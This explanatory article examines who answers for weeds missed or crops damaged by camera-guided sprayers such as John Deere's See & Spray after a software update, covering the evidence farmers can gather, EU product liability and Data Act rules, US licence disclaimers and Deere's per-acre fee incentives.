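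An annual check of sprayers could follow the same principle without testing every machine. Each manufacturer could pay an independent institute to audit its current software on a random sample of farms and publish the results.

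## Who answers for a missed weed or a damaged crop

Suppose a farmer sprays 50 hectares of soybean at medium sensitivity, a few days after a software update to the sprayer. Three weeks later, pigweeds stand above the crop. Another herbicide application would cost about $2,450 at the Arkansas average of $49 per hectare, and some of the pigweeds may already be too tall for it to kill. Whether the manufacturer must pay for any of this depends on the farmer's evidence, the guarantees in the contract and the farm's location.

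### Five possible causes

The update may have made the software worse at recognising small pigweeds, but there are at least four other explanations. To win compensation for a faulty update, the farmer would generally have to show that the update probably caused the loss.

| Possible cause | Where pigweeds would survive | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Where the nozzles stayed shut | Images, and the results of both software versions on them |
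| Sensitivity too low | Where the nozzles stayed shut | The setting and the threshold behind it |
| Wind or bad timing | Beside or at the edge of sprayed patches | Nozzle log, speed, boom height and weather |
| Herbicide resistance | In sprayed patches | A broadcast strip and a laboratory test of the plants |
| Late emergence | Anywhere, if the herbicide had no lasting effect in the soil | Images without the weeds |

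The farmer can keep weather notes and collect plants for testing, but much of the other evidence comes from the machine. According to AgTechNavigator's *Beyond spraying* (2026), John Deere's customers receive maps of where the sprayer applied herbicide and, with the new See & Scout function, maps of weed pressure. The farmer can use the herbicide map to tell resistant weeds from missed ones if it is detailed enough to show where individual nozzles opened.

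The weed-pressure map is less helpful. In AgWeb's *John Deere Announces Updates to See & Spray*, Deere marketing manager Josh Ladd calls weed-pressure data "an incredibly powerful proof point" for decisions on the farm. But the data come from the same cameras and software that direct the nozzles, so a seedling the detector missed would presumably be missing from the map too. A later pass could map the plant once it had grown, but the plant might then look like a weed that emerged after the first pass.

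Comparison strips would help more. Suppose the farmer had left one strip unsprayed and broadcast the herbicide on another. The table shows invented counts from three weeks after spraying.

| Treatment | Pigweeds per 1,000 m² |
|---|---|
| Unsprayed | 200 |
| Broadcast | 20 |
| Targeted, new software | 60 |
| Targeted, old software (estimated from saved images) | 45 |

Broadcast spraying removed 90% of the pigweeds, so resistance and late emergence can't explain most of the survivors. About 20 of the 60 would have survived broadcast spraying too, and the other 40 survived because the spraying was targeted. The old software would also have missed 25 of those 40, so the update accounts for the remaining 15, a quarter of all survivors.

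That may not be enough to win the case. Even with 45 surviving pigweeds instead of 60, the farmer would probably have had to spray again, so the update might not have caused that expense. The farmer could instead blame targeted spraying for all 40 extra weeds. The manufacturer would reply that researchers had already published the miss rates at medium sensitivity and recommended a higher setting for pigweed.

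The farmer also has to lay out the strips before spraying, so a farmer who first suspects a problem three weeks later can't create them. The estimate for the old software requires images that the manufacturer may not have kept.

### What a saved explanation would add

The most useful explanation to save would be the weed probability the software gave each plant and the decision threshold. Suppose the old version gave a seedling a weed probability of 0.75 and the new version gives it 0.65. With a medium threshold of 0.7, only the old version would have sprayed it. At the highest sensitivity, with a threshold of 0.4, both would have sprayed it.

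These numbers show that the update changed the result and that a different setting would have prevented the miss. The manufacturer could point out that the operator chooses the setting. A brochure for See & Spray Select, a John Deere system for fallow land, tells operators "you're still in control" because they can adjust the sensitivity. The farmer could answer that medium sensitivity had worked until the update and that nobody had warned of a change.

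A heatmap would add less, because it can at best suggest why the software missed a plant, not how many it missed. Saving the image and the exact software version is more important, because the manufacturer can use them to produce a heatmap later.

Saving every image would be difficult. Deere's sprayer has 36 cameras, and if each took ten one-megabyte photographs a second, the machine would produce about 1.3 terabytes an hour. Keeping one image in a thousand, chosen at random, would reduce this to about 1.3 gigabytes, or roughly 1,300 images, an hour. These would rarely include the plant in dispute, but they could show whether the miss rate had risen after the update.

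### European product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive counts software as a product, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example.

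Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software under the manufacturer's control, including an update. Courts may still have to decide whether this directive or the earlier one applies to a 2027 update to a sprayer sold in 2025. The machine is older than the new rules, but the update is software and could count as a new product.

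None of this would help the soybean farmer much, because the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, which almost certainly includes a crop grown for sale. The directive also compensates only natural persons, so a farm company could not claim for its own losses, and its preamble excludes purely economic loss.

| Loss from a defective sprayer | Covered by the directive? |
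|---|---|
| Lower yield because of missed weeds | No, if the crop is for sale |
| Lettuce for sale, killed as weeds | No |
| Damage to the sprayer itself | No |
| A neighbour's private garden, killed by spray | Yes |
| Injury to a farm worker | Yes |

A smallholder whose family eats part of the crop might have a better case, since the directive covers property used both privately and professionally. The farmer would still have to show that the product was defective, which the directive defines as lacking the safety that people can expect or that the law requires. A missed weed is not obviously a safety problem, but courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to do so, and a lawyer could argue that a weed sprayer is such a product.

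The neighbour with the ruined garden would have several advantages over the farmer. If the neighbour presented a plausible claim, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to comply. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the neighbour had shown that the defect or link was likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut these presumptions, but it could not exclude its liability by contract. The neighbour would have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

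The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The disclosure rule would probably not have covered weed cameras, because they are unlikely to count as high-risk.

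The farmer's main claim in Europe would therefore be under the sales contract and national law, which the directive leaves in place. Such a claim would be much easier if the contract made a precise promise, such as a guaranteed hit rate for small pigweeds at a stated setting. The farmer could then prove a breach with a field test, without having to show that an update was responsible.

### Access to machine data

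European farmers have stronger rights to evidence of a machine's failure than to compensation for it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, lets the user of a connected machine obtain the data it generates, free of charge and at the same quality the manufacturer has. The user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an agronomist investigating missed weeds. According to *Digital Regulation Essentials*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, most of the rules have applied since September 2025, and a duty to design machines so that users can access the data followed in September 2026.

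The Act covers raw data and data that the company has processed only enough to make them usable. A summary by another law firm, A&O Shearman's *European Commission clarifies key concepts of the Data Act in updated FAQs*, reports that the European Commission considers images from cameras on farm machinery to be covered. The Commission regards these cameras as "sophisticated sensors", unlike cameras used for creative photography. A court could disagree, since the Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) notes that its answers are not authoritative.

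The Act does not cover information that a company derives from raw data with complex proprietary algorithms. That probably excludes the software's weed labels and confidence scores, but the farmer could prove a miss without them. If a photograph shows a pigweed and the nozzle log shows that the nozzle above it stayed shut, the sprayer missed the plant. The farmer would still need the manufacturer's help to find out whether the old software would have sprayed it.

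The right to images covers only data that the manufacturer designed the machine to make retrievable, so it is of little use if the sprayer deletes images immediately. Before a sale, the seller must explain what data the machine can generate, whether it can store that data and, where applicable, for how long. A farmer who wants evidence for a later dispute should ask specifically about images. The manufacturer can also withhold trade secrets if the two sides do not agree on how to keep them confidential.

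If a contractor does the spraying, the farmer may have no direct right to the data. The Act gives that right to whoever owns or rents the machine or receives its digital services, which is normally the contractor. A farmer could solve this by requiring the contractor to hand over the spray map, settings and software version.

Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Deere will give farmers and independent repairers wider access to diagnostic software for ten years, according to *John Deere agrees to expand repair tool access under FTC settlement* (Vilhauer, 2026). This access is unlikely to include a sprayer's images. A farmer who sued could demand relevant records from Deere through the court, provided the company still had them.

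### American warranties and disclaimers

In the United States, farmers accept licence agreements that leave them with much of the risk. The 2024 licence for See & Spray (John Deere, 2023) allowed the company to update the software during the term and collect data from the machine. Sprayers using the feature had to connect to Deere's online system at least every three days, so Deere may have received some records long before a farmer noticed surviving weeds.

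The same licence excluded implied warranties, including any warranty that the software was fit for a particular purpose. A dealer's assurance that the sprayer would catch nearly every pigweed would not have created a warranty. Deere remained liable where the law did not let it exclude liability, and for gross negligence and breaches of product liability statutes. That licence expired at the end of 2024, and later versions may differ.

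The licence for the software on Deere's G5 displays has stricter terms. John Deere promises for one year that the software will work substantially as the operator's manual specifies, and offers to repair or replace it if it doesn't. It excludes liability for crop loss and limits any damages to the price of the display and software licence. The agreement also covers other software that interacts with the display, so Deere could argue that the limits apply to weed detection. John Deere's *Agreements*, a list on the company's website, dates this licence to April 2023.

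Courts don't enforce every disclaimer, and state laws differ. But the soybean farmer would probably have to show either that the software performed worse than the manual said it would or that the exclusions were invalid. If the manual gives no hit rate for small pigweeds, it would be hard to prove that the new version performed worse than stated.

Federal law also forbids the person applying a herbicide from using it in a way that conflicts with its label, even if software controls the nozzles. A farmer who sprays again to rescue the crop must therefore stay within the label's dose limits and wait the required interval between applications. If spray damages a neighbour's crop, the neighbour may sue the farmer first. Under the G5 licence, the farmer also agrees to cover third-party claims against Deere over the use of the software, including claims that result from Deere's own negligence.

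### Fees for unsprayed land

Deere charges $5 per unsprayed in-crop acre ($12.36 per hectare), which gives it a small financial reason to prefer software that sprays less. If the sprayer treats 40% of a hectare, the farmer pays about $7.40 for the other 60%. A missed weed can therefore increase both the apparent herbicide saving and Deere's fee.

The three-year Arkansas trial shows how large this effect could be. From the average areas that Avent and colleagues report, the fees for the two sprays each season would be:

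highest sensitivity: (0.421 + 0.507) × $12.36 = $11.47 per hectare

lowest sensitivity: (0.587 + 0.519) × $12.36 = $13.67 per hectare

Deere would earn $2.20 more per hectare at the setting that left four times as many Palmer amaranth escapes. Most of that difference comes from the first spray, the only one where the area sprayed differed significantly between the two settings. The farmer's total costs would still fall because of the herbicide savings, so the farmer would see no sign of a problem in that season's bill.

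John Deere guarantees savings in the volume of product applied, according to a footnote in its *Getting Started with See & Spray Premium*. The company does not promise a refund for surviving weeds under the guarantee, although Ladd describes the guarantee in John Deere (2025) as "aligning cost with performance".

Deere has a strong reason not to act on this incentive, and the incentive alone does not show that it has. Avent and colleagues put the cost of adding See & Spray Premium to a sprayer at $40,000 to $80,000. An extra $2.20 per hectare would bring in $40,000 only after about 18,000 hectares, so losing one customer could easily cost Deere more than it gained from missed weeds.

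This argument works best for failures that farmers notice and blame on the machine. If an update left half the weeds standing, dealers would hear about it within weeks. A slow increase in weed seeds in the soil is much harder to trace, and farmers might blame the weather or herbicide resistance. A farmer deciding whether to buy from Deere again would have the same trouble identifying the cause as one who has to prove it in court.

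The 2024 licence avoided the incentive by charging for every acre the sprayer crossed with the feature switched on, so missed weeds did not raise the fee. But a farmer with a very weedy field paid the full rate even if the machine saved almost no herbicide.

Farmers can now also pay $28,000 a year for unlimited use, in which case Deere earns nothing extra when the sprayer misses a weed. The price equals the fee for 5,600 unsprayed acres. If the sprayer leaves half of each field unsprayed, unlimited use is cheaper above 11,200 acres a year, counting each pass over the same field separately.

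Deere has also stopped charging for targeted spraying on fallow land. AgTechNavigator reports that the change took effect after 1 April 2026 and also applies to new machines. John Deere's *See & Spray Gen 2* lists fallow spraying as free on the Gen 2 sprayers and spraying in crops as requiring a renewable licence.

### No known court case over missed weeds

No lawsuit over weeds missed by a camera-guided sprayer appears to be public. That is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few farmers would gain much from suing. In the soybean example, another application costs $2,450, probably less than an expert witness would charge. Under the G5 licence, disputes also go to courts in Rock Island County, Illinois, and the losing side must pay the winner's reasonable legal costs. Dealers may settle some complaints privately with a discount or free repair.

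Compensation can depend heavily on records, as the farmers' lawsuit against Deere over access to repairs shows. Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, reports that Missouri farmer Jared Wilson has asked a federal court to suspend the deadlines in a proposed $99 million settlement. Wilson examined the records of 13 farms in six states and alleges that repair invoices are missing, some records are duplicated, and some list repairs to machines the farmers had already sold. The payments come from a fixed fund, and farmers with missing or incorrect records may receive less than their share.
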